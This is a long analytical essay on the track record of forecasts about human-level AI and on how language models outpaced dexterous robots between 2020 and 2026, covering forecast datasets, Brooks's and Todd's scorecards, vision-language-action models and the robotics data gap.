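Missed dates for driverless cars fit a common belief that AI always arrives later than its promoters expect. Testing that belief for general intelligence requires a systematic list of forecasts, because people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled such a list for the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. They searched publications from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

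### Turning sentences into dates

Forecasters phrase their predictions differently, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, the midpoint of a range, or the middle answer when a source summarised several experts. Some wording was ambiguous. A prediction made in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years" could be dated to 2030 or to 2015, the midpoint between 2000 and 2030. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later re-examined the list in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and pointed out that the midpoint method can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people probably mean much the same by them.

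According to one folk theory, forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years because this lets them claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. If the forecasts had been spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would have fallen in that range. They called this weak evidence for the theory, which seems right, since the midpoint method may have created part of the cluster. Whenever Armstrong read "within forty years" as a range, he recorded its midpoint, twenty years.

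Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI. If the law were true, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a forecaster of 30 would expect to wait about fifty years and one of 60 about twenty.

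### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, and just like the 15 forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding about experts in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread column in the spreadsheet.

The column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight entries. That label apparently covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Armstrong and Sotala had treated the 62 forecasts with this label as the experts' and compared them with the other 33. The supposed experts therefore included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, but not the AI researchers Marcus Hutter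 and Ben Goertzel. Moravec, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each had forecasts in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and explained that the meaning of his coding had later been misunderstood. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
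|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, but they are tiny. The percentages in the middle column match 7 forecasts out of 13, 6 out of 22, 7 out of 15 and 1 out of 8. Armstrong thought that every group except the last still favoured 10 to 25 years, but for ordinary AI researchers this rests on only about six forecasts. The optimism of AGI researchers is also hard to interpret. They may know more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may choose to work on it.

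AI Impacts cut the list from 95 forecasts to 65. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, forecasts repeated by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general intelligence, and it added a few that the original search had missed. In the corrected data, the median forecast was that human-level AI would become more likely than not in 2037. Forecasts made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI about equally far in the future. The exceptions were the six made before 1980, all of which gave a wait shorter than the 30-year median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

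AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates for AI roughly a decade later than similar people gave in public statements, presumably because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. In *AI Timelines*, AI Impacts also judged that experts probably underestimate the time to human-level AI, apparently by decades.

### Few forecasts from few circles

The list is also less varied than its length suggests. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 with people such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, but that would bring the total to 75. The right number is probably 19, since he also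 says that the first three groups make up about 70% of the list.

The people who searched for forecasts probably affected what they found. MIRI commissioned the list, its website LessWrong published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the group of futurists. People from another part of the field might have found quite different forecasts. Futurists on one mailing list also read each other's arguments, so 18 forecasts from them contain less information than 18 from strangers.

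Muehlhauser's reading of the history further reduces the number of independent failures. He concluded that excitement about general intelligence peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterward discussed it as a possibility within the next few decades. For 1971 to 1992, the list contains only three individual forecasts, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power.

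AI had another boom in the 1980s, mainly in expert systems. By 1986 R1, a program that worked out how to configure computers for customers' orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Spending on AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues what would happen if expectations rose too high. Investors who lost money when the boom ended had bet on narrow products, so their losses are evidence about the market for expert systems rather than a second failed forecast of general intelligence.

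Before 1973, a handful of prominent people wrongly predicted human-level AI. Over the next two decades, a few made forecasts by extrapolating computing power, and most of the later forecasts were for dates that had not yet arrived when Armstrong and Sotala counted them. The claim that experts have been wrongly predicting human-level AI for seventy years is therefore exaggerated.

### Performance and competence

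*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which Brooks published in 2017, gives several explanations for bad forecasts. The most important for robots is that people confuse performance with competence, crediting a machine with the wider abilities of a person who can do the same task. His example was a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who gave that description could also say roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee and whether a Frisbee is edible, but the labelling programs of 2017 could not.

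The explanation fits the driverless-car forecasts well. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then issues a licence that lasts for decades. This works because the examiner can assume the learner knows what police officers are doing when they block a road. An hour of equally good driving by a machine does not justify that assumption, but it looked just as convincing to investors and journalists. The companies also had a commercial interest in predicting early dates, so the confusion was probably not the only cause of the forecasts.

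Radiology is a less clear case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, forecast that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than people. A decade later the profession is still growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes the two reasons Hinton now gives. Hospitals ordered more scans as AI made them cheaper to interpret, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only read scans.

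Hinton misjudged the job by treating one task as if it were the whole profession, which resembles the error Brooks described. But he didn't overrate the machines much at that task. By his account, US regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. The growth in demand has nothing to do with how good the software is, and it would have upset the forecast even if the software had been perfect.

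A current model that can describe the photograph in Brooks's example can also answer the questions about Frisbees. His warning was sound in 2017, when a correct label was no evidence of the other abilities, but it gave no indication of how long they would take to develop.

### Four fallacies

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies that she thought had misled AI researchers. The one closest to the argument about robots is a modern version of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. It is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that each success at a single task is a step towards general intelligence.

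Deep Blue supports Mitchell's argument, since IBM's chess chips led to almost nothing outside chess. Language models fit it less well. Developers trained the early ones to predict the next word of a text, which looks like a narrow task, yet larger programs trained in much the same way later wrote software and proved theorems. Someone who in 2019 called such a program a step towards more general machines was right. A defender of Mitchell could reply that predicting text was never narrow, because people write about everything. That is plausible, but few people could have been sure of it from the clumsy paragraphs the early programs produced. Mitchell's argument is that assuming a continuum exists is a fallacy, which doesn't rule one out in a particular case. To judge whether there is one, a forecaster has to look at how the method behaves with more data and computing power.

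Mitchell's other three fallacies are easier to match with cases already described. People assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine, which Moravec's experience with the Cart contradicts. They are also misled by names borrowed from human abilities, which Mitchell called wishful mnemonics, such as Honda's label "gesture" for ASIMO's programmed response to a wave. Finally, they assume that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body. Of the four, this looks the least like a fallacy in 2026, at least for mathematics, where programs without bodies have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

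All four fallacies lead to forecasts that are too early, so avoiding them would not have protected a forecaster from predicting dates that were too late.

Brooks's essay allows for both. It begins with an adage by Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks also discussed the adage in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The adage summarizes many histories reasonably well, but it is hard to use because nobody can tell in advance when the short run ends. A forecaster who applied it to AI in 2022 could have justified almost any date.

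### How Brooks scored himself

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, that some would happen "by" a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050.

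In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judged that his 2018 forecasts had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic at the time. He had also collected twenty forecasts by industry executives about self-driving cars. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

Brooks deserves credit for publishing dates and returning to them every year, which few forecasters do. But the form of his forecasts makes them easier to get right. One was that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would appear no earlier than 2028. That forecast is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2090, and only an arrival before 2028 can refute it. A long run of successes with such forecasts shows that Brooks was rarely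 too pessimistic, but not that he knew when things would happen.

Driverless taxis came closest to arriving earlier than Brooks had forecast. He had said that no major US city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this eight years before that date. He does not count it, because people at a remote centre advise the cars when they get stuck. He is right that this isn't what companies had promised, but his date was still about eight years too late as a forecast of when passengers could take such a ride.

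Brooks did better on AI research. He forecast that a successor to deep learning would be widely recognized as the "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, and that its main ideas were already in print. Language models fit this description, since the design behind them dates from June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea what the successor would be.

In mid-2026 Brooks decided to stop printing his long tables. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared seven forecasts for 2026 to 2028 correct ahead of time, which left 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would probably double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a year. By November Waymo was serving 15 metropolitan areas, already more than he had expected for the whole year. It would still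 have to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong, so his forecast will probably hold.

### The opposite error

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) did a similar exercise for the 18 months to October 2026, comparing several groups' forecasts with what happened, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
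|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
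| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI researchers did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who heard that something would happen in six months and allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This ranking reverses the pattern of the driverless-car forecasts, in which executives were the least reliable source.

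Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will predict about 10% after another 18 months, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 32%.

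Other evidence suggests that "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey that had asked, a year ahead, how AI would perform at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Where the median was clearly wrong, it was too low, by about 13 points on a test of using a computer and 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

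Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd thinks he and most of the others were right to expect little effect on national output and employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania considers the claim that AI will improve very fast clearly vindicated, but he is still waiting for AI to transform the world. Brooks similarly thinks people go wrong by assuming that new research ideas, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy all proceed at the same speed.

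Brooks's and Todd's verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they scored different things. Brooks asked mainly about machines that move people or handle objects, and found that even his cautious dates had been optimistic. Todd looked at mathematics, programming, office work and revenue. Neither would have learned much about the other's subject from his own results.

### What old failures say about a new forecast

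Suppose somebody has announced every January since 1950 that human-level AI will arrive within twenty years. By the end of 2025, 56 of these forecasts had come due, and all 56 had failed. The failures show that this person's announcements carry no information, but they don't show whether the remaining wait is short or long, because the record so far would be the same if human-level AI arrived in 2040 or in 2140.

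The years without success do say a little by themselves. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of an event from nothing except how often it has failed to happen. After *n* years without it, the chance that it occurs within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956, 70 years before 2026, so the formula gives a 20/91 chance, or about 22%, of success in the next twenty years. This figure deserves little weight, because the formula ignores everything researchers have learned since 1956 and the result depends on where one starts counting. It does show that seventy years of disappointment alone is a poor reason to be confident that another twenty will pass without success.

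Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. They expected experts to do badly because experts judge well when they get quick feedback, and a forecast of human-level AI may get none for decades. The same caution applies to people who are sure that AI is far away. Correcting for past optimism is also risky. AI Impacts assumed that experts lean towards early dates, but anyone who had therefore moved the researchers' estimate for a famous mathematical problem beyond 2054 would have made an inaccurate forecast even less accurate.

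Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only time and money from work that needs a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of the second kind, and said that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. Forecasters who rely on computing power, as Moravec did, assume that no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that they often give no argument for this.

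The early failures therefore count most heavily against new forecasts that repeat the old reasoning. If a company shows a robot folding one kind of shirt and promises a household servant in five years, the history of such promises is a good reason for doubt. That history is much weaker evidence against a forecast that extends a measured trend, particularly if the forecaster has been checking it against results. I. J. Good did not learn until 1978 that his 1962 forecast was wrong. Todd had found and corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. But this feedback covers only what the tests measure, so even predicting every FrontierMath score correctly gives a forecaster no practice at predicting when a robot will be able to keep house for strangers.

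## 2020 to 2026: general-purpose models arrive before dexterous robots

Between 2020 and 2026, programs without bodies learned to do much of the intellectual work that people do, while robots still struggled with housework. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* contrasts language models, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with robots that have trouble folding a bedsheet. Moravec's 2003 plan had the opposite order, with useful robots first and general reasoning last.

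### How a program learns from text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers break a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English needs about 50,000 of them, as Brooks explains in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). The network represents each token as a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Training adjusts these lists until tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. "Orange" may end up close to "red" in some respects and "fruit" in others.

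The network then takes in part of a text and gives every token a probability of coming next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the training procedure measures the error as

loss = −ln *p*

Suppose the text reads "She knocked over the full glass and the water", and the next word is "spilled". If the network gave "spilled" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9; at a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.7. The training procedure then slightly changes billions of settings to make that word more likely. Nobody gives the network rules about water, but to predict many sentences like this one, it has to somehow represent what happens when glasses fall over. By training on trillions of tokens, language models acquired much of the common-sense knowledge that Lenat's staff had tried to enter by hand.

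Developers later added other kinds of training. They had people compare pairs of answers, then trained models to give the preferred kind more often. They also had models practise on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Finally, they gave models tools, letting them search the web or run software and use the result in their next step.

By December 2026 the best models could do most kinds of intellectual work that people do at a computer, at least for tasks of a few hours. In November they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as their example of a problem that needs a new idea. Language models also pass Turing's test of typed conversation, as Ma and Narayanan point out. These models still make mistakes, but they are not narrow, and their breadth matters as much as the difficulty of what they can do. Deep Blue could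 only play chess, but a single language model can work on a proof, repair a program, translate a letter and explain a joke.

Brooks admits that this success astonished him and others. Nearly everyone had expected a program to need some experience of the world before it could use language well.

### What is left of the necessity claim

Language models are a serious problem for the claim that a machine cannot have general intelligence without a body and physical skill. Ma and Narayanan call an agent intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience, and they argue that none of the four requires a body. Prediction does not require grounding either, since a model can predict text from statistical patterns. The other three do require grounding, but a digital world can provide it. Motivation, for instance, requires a way to rank some states of that world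 above others, and understanding causes requires acting in it and observing what changes.

Their example is an imaginary agent on a server that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each brings in, and does more of whatever pays. A human helper transfers money and gets it past checks meant to block bots, but contributes no ideas.

A program that checks mathematical proofs rejects an invalid step however plausible it sounds. A model that trains with such a checker gets consistent feedback from something outside its own text, which is grounding in Ma and Narayanan's sense, even though the model has no body.

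They also answer objections, including one they trace partly to Hubert Dreyfus, that physical experience teaches people things words cannot express. They reply that digital signals can carry such information, because samples taken at more than twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to reconstruct it exactly. This is correct, but it only shows that people could record the information, and hardly anyone has done so for touch.

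Another objection is that a machine without a body would lack physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan answer that an agent in a digital world does not need it. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on their definition, and anyone who thinks a generally intelligent machine must be able to learn to repair a bicycle will reject it.

A defender of the necessity claim can also reply that language models learned from people who had bodies and drew on physical experience when they wrote. On this view, a body is still necessary, but it need not belong to the machine. That seems right as history, but it gives up the part of the claim that mattered to roboticists, because the claim is no longer a reason to build a robot to achieve general intelligence.

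Ma and Narayanan conceded in January 2026 that AI would probably arise first in machines with bodies, because a rich enough digital environment is hard to build. By the end of the year, they seemed to have overestimated how likely machines with bodies were to come first.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Language models also changed robotics. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers first used language and vision programs as separate parts, while a conventional controller moved the robot. From about 2022, researchers began to train single networks, called vision-language-action models, that turn pictures and words into movements.

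A well-documented example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used it to control wheeled robots with two arms. If someone asks such a robot to put the dishes in the sink, the process is as follows:

1. Four cameras take pictures, one facing forwards, one facing backwards and one on each wrist. Sensors report the positions of the joints.
2. The software cuts the pictures into patches and turns the patches, the instruction and the joint positions into lists of numbers, much as a language model does with tokens.
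3. The network, which has already learned from text and pictures on the web, writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the plate".
4. A smaller part of the network, the "action expert", uses the description and new pictures to produce a short series of movements.
5. Each movement is a set of 18 or 19 numbers, which are targets for the arms, grippers and torso and speeds for the base. The robot receives 50 sets a second, and simple controllers drive the motors towards them.
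6. The cameras take more pictures, and the process repeats.

The fourth step starts from random numbers. During training, the developers take a real movement *a* from a demonstration and mix it with random noise ω:

mixture = τ*a* + (1 − τ)ω

The mixture goes from pure noise when τ is 0 to the real movement when τ is 1. The network learns to estimate ω − *a*, the noise minus the movement. When the robot is running, the network starts with noise and subtracts a tenth of the estimated difference in each of ten steps. If the right setting for one joint is 0.6 and the random starting value is −0.4, the difference is −1.0. With perfect estimates, each step adds 0.1 and the tenth reaches 0.6.

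This method is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. A robot can grip a plate by its left or right edge, but a network that averaged the two would close the gripper on the middle of the plate. With this method, the robot grips one edge or the other, depending on the starting noise.

Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot and questions about web images. When they left out the web data, the robot did about as well at its usual chores but significantly worse with kinds of objects it had never handled.

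Broad training also seems to help robots handle unfamiliar objects. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested several models on four tasks, such as folding shorts and unzipping a bag. π0, an earlier version of the model, succeeded about 72% of the time under standard conditions and about 14 percentage points less often with unfamiliar objects. A simpler network without such broad training fell from 48% to 5%. But two other vision-language-action models succeeded only about 13% of the time even under standard conditions, so this type of model does not guarantee good results.

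A robot can also have such a network and still fail to use what the network learned from the web. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports that π0.5 put an aubergine on a plate in four attempts out of five, but failed all five times when it had to pick out the aubergine as the ingredient for ratatouille. Any good language model could have named the right vegetable in 2025, though it could not have put it on the plate. Over 20 attempts of each kind, π0.5 scored 95% on plain requests and 0% on requests that required knowledge of the world. The paper's own system, Pigey, scored 100% on both, so the technology of 2026 could solve the problem.

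### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets. They also varied the number of places used for training from 3 to 104. In mock homes, the version trained in 104 places did about as well as one that had trained in the test rooms. For these simple chores, working in an unfamiliar home was apparently no longer the main difficulty.

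Its successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), could also fold laundry with a robot it had no folding data from. Its folding data came from other robots, mostly with small, light arms. Connected to a pair of longer, heavier industrial arms, it folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, steering those arms through the task for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model also used a different technique from operators of the small robot, who usually approached the cloth at an angle. On the large robot it gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the longer arms better.

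Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It is hard to be sure which tasks are new. Their best-known example was putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, which π0.7 could do only when a person coached it step by step. In their own data, they found just two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in a public dataset also used for training, a robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, which Chollet described, that an observer can infer little about the ability to learn from a success without knowing the training history.

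Two companies reported larger tests in homes in 2026. In July, Sunday announced that its wheeled robot, Memo, had folded laundry with 99.1% success in places it had never seen. According to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), the items ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. Memo learned the basic skills from people wearing gloves fitted with sensors, and robots at the company then improved those skills through practice. If the rate applies to each garment, Memo fails on about one in 111, or roughly one a month for a household that washes 30 garments a week. Memo is also learning to vacuum, sort toys and make coffee, but it can't yet do these reliably.

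Figure, which makes humanoid robots, published results for its Helix 2.5 model on 17 September. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes its robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes near San Francisco. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, while a model not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour did so in 9%. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that the robots had practised these chores elsewhere. The improvement is impressive evidence for broad training. Still, if failures were independent, a household that asked for three chores would get all three done only 18% of the time.

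Memo is reliable at one chore in almost any home, and Figure's robot is moderately good at three chores. A robot that kept house for strangers would need to be as reliable as Memo across a far wider range of work than Figure tested.

Robot skills are also harder to copy than other software. Kurzweil's point was that anyone can copy what a program has learned. This holds for a language model, which gives much the same answers in any data centre. It is less true for robots because of what Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, call the embodiment gap, which is the work still needed to turn a model or dataset that many robots can share into the movement of one particular robot. "Lift the cup" means the same for every robot, but a two-fingered hand needs a different grasp from a five-fingered one.

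Domae and colleagues classified 21 systems and groups of methods by what they share between robots and by where most of the remaining work lies. For some, that work is connecting a plan to skills the robot has. For others, it is matching the model's output to the robot's controls, or keeping steady contact with an object. They did not judge it to be safe stopping and recovery after a failure for any of the 21. They warn that this does not mean the problem is solved, only that it has not yet become a central subject of research. Readers cannot tell from a success rate of 56%, for instance, whether the failures in the other 44% of trials were harmless or caused damage.

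### Why sprinting came before housework

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Understanding AI (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The fastest robot at the previous year's games had taken more than 20 seconds, and ASIMO would have needed 3 minutes and 45 seconds at its top speed in 2000.

A robot that sprints or dances deals mainly with its own body and the floor, and as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Engineers can therefore simulate running and jumping quite accurately and do most of the training on a computer. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a layer of whole-body control software trained entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 simulations running at once. Even at real-time speed, an hour of this would provide almost 23 years of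 practice. Figure also varied the simulations at random, as OpenAI had done for its Rubik's cube hand.

Objects are much harder to simulate. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when someone picks them up. Friction alone can make the difference between success and failure. To hold a glass of mass *m* between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

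*N* = *mg* / (2μ)

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ measures how well the finger grips the glass. Suppose the full glass weighs 0.4 kilograms. With a μ of 0.6, each finger needs a force of about 3.3 newtons. If water on the glass reduces μ to 0.2, each needs 9.8 newtons. A robot that had practised only with dry glasses would drop this one, and one that always squeezed hard enough for wet glasses would crush a paper cup.

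People avoid this problem by feeling the glass begin to slip. Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops a match and takes about four times as long.

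A 2026 Hindustan Times article says that the top robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, but it also quotes Ludovic Righetti of New York University on how much less sensitive they are. A person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, while robot hands still provide little information about what they are holding.

The same article describes what Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot trained in simulation may perform a routine perfectly until it meets a kerb or a small child that the simulation left out. A sprint in 8.86 seconds is therefore very strong evidence of skill at sprinting but, like ASIMO's walking, almost no evidence of general intelligence. Buyers seem to have noticed the difference, since more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data.

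### The data gap

Language models had the internet to learn from, and robots have nothing similar. Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of remote-controlled robot demonstrations he knew of, which matched video to motor commands, totaled about one year. Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes machines that sort packages.

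A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Meta's Llama 3 model learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11.25 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute, day and night, would need

11,250,000,000,000 / (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 89,000 years

If companies collected only one year of robot data every year, they would need 100,000 years to catch up. Goldberg does not expect it to take that long, but he uses the figure to argue that remote-controlled demonstrations, the usual source of robot data, will not be enough, and he considers the alternatives.

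| Source | Amount of data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robots | About 1 year in the largest collection | Slow, and needs skilled operators |
| Simulation | Almost unlimited | Inaccurate about contact and friction |
| Videos on YouTube | About 35,000 years | No motor commands, and flat pictures do not give exact movements |
| Robots already at work | 22 years from Ambi's machines, collected over 4 years | Covers only jobs that robots can already do |

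Goldberg prefers the last solution. He would combine learning with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell for a specific job, then use the data they collect to teach them related jobs. Waymo did something like this with driving.

The gap would close quickly if there were enough robots. A fleet of 10,000, each working eight hours a day, would collect about 3,300 years of data annually and reach 100,000 years in three decades. A fleet of 100,000 would take three years. But few customers will buy 10,000 robots that don't yet work well, so companies are paying for data in other ways. Hindustan Times describes Asimov, a San Francisco startup that offers a free three-hour clean by a person covered in sensors. AgiBot has built a "data factory" in Shanghai that includes a mock convenience store, where people steer robots through tasks.

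Measuring data in years is also questionable. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared amounts of information instead and calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. Text looks like the larger source in Goldberg's comparison, but vision looks larger in LeCun's because a second of video contains far more information than a second of reading. Much of that information is repetitive, so neither count shows how much useful experience a robot needs.

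Robots may also need less data than Goldberg's comparison suggests, because a vision-language-action model begins with a network that has already learned from the web. Sunday found that a single additional example could teach its model a new behaviour that carried over to unfamiliar places. If that holds for many kinds of task, the one-year collection was a much better start than it looked.

### Brooks's case against learning from video

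In September 2025 Brooks argued that the humanoid robots of the time would not learn to be dexterous, despite the billions of dollars investors were spending on them. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to take over people's manual work within decades. He mainly criticized Tesla and Figure, which planned to train robots on videos of people using their hands. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, for example, announced a partnership with Brookfield, a company that owns over 100,000 homes, to build a huge collection of training data. It also reported that robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone.

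Brooks started from the three great successes of learning from data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he argued, engineers first put the data into a suitable form, which they could do because people already had ways to record and transmit it. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Cameras preserve what a viewer needs, and writing does the same for language. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch, so a company that collects only video is collecting the wrong data.

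The history is persuasive, but the conclusion also requires that robots need touch for these tasks, and the match experiment does not quite establish this. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though slowly, and she had spent her life learning to do such things with touch. A robot that has never had touch might learn another way.

One commenter on Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can pull the right object out of a bag without looking. Another commenter suggested that sensors such as ultrasound could replace touch. Brooks did not dispute this, and said he was arguing against relying on ordinary cameras alone.

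A third commenter suggested that robots might become dexterous from enough video, just as language models mastered language from text alone. Sceptics had said that was impossible because words refer to things outside the text. The comparison is probably the most awkward point for Brooks, though the same commenter doubted that anyone could collect enough video, which is the problem Goldberg's gap describes.

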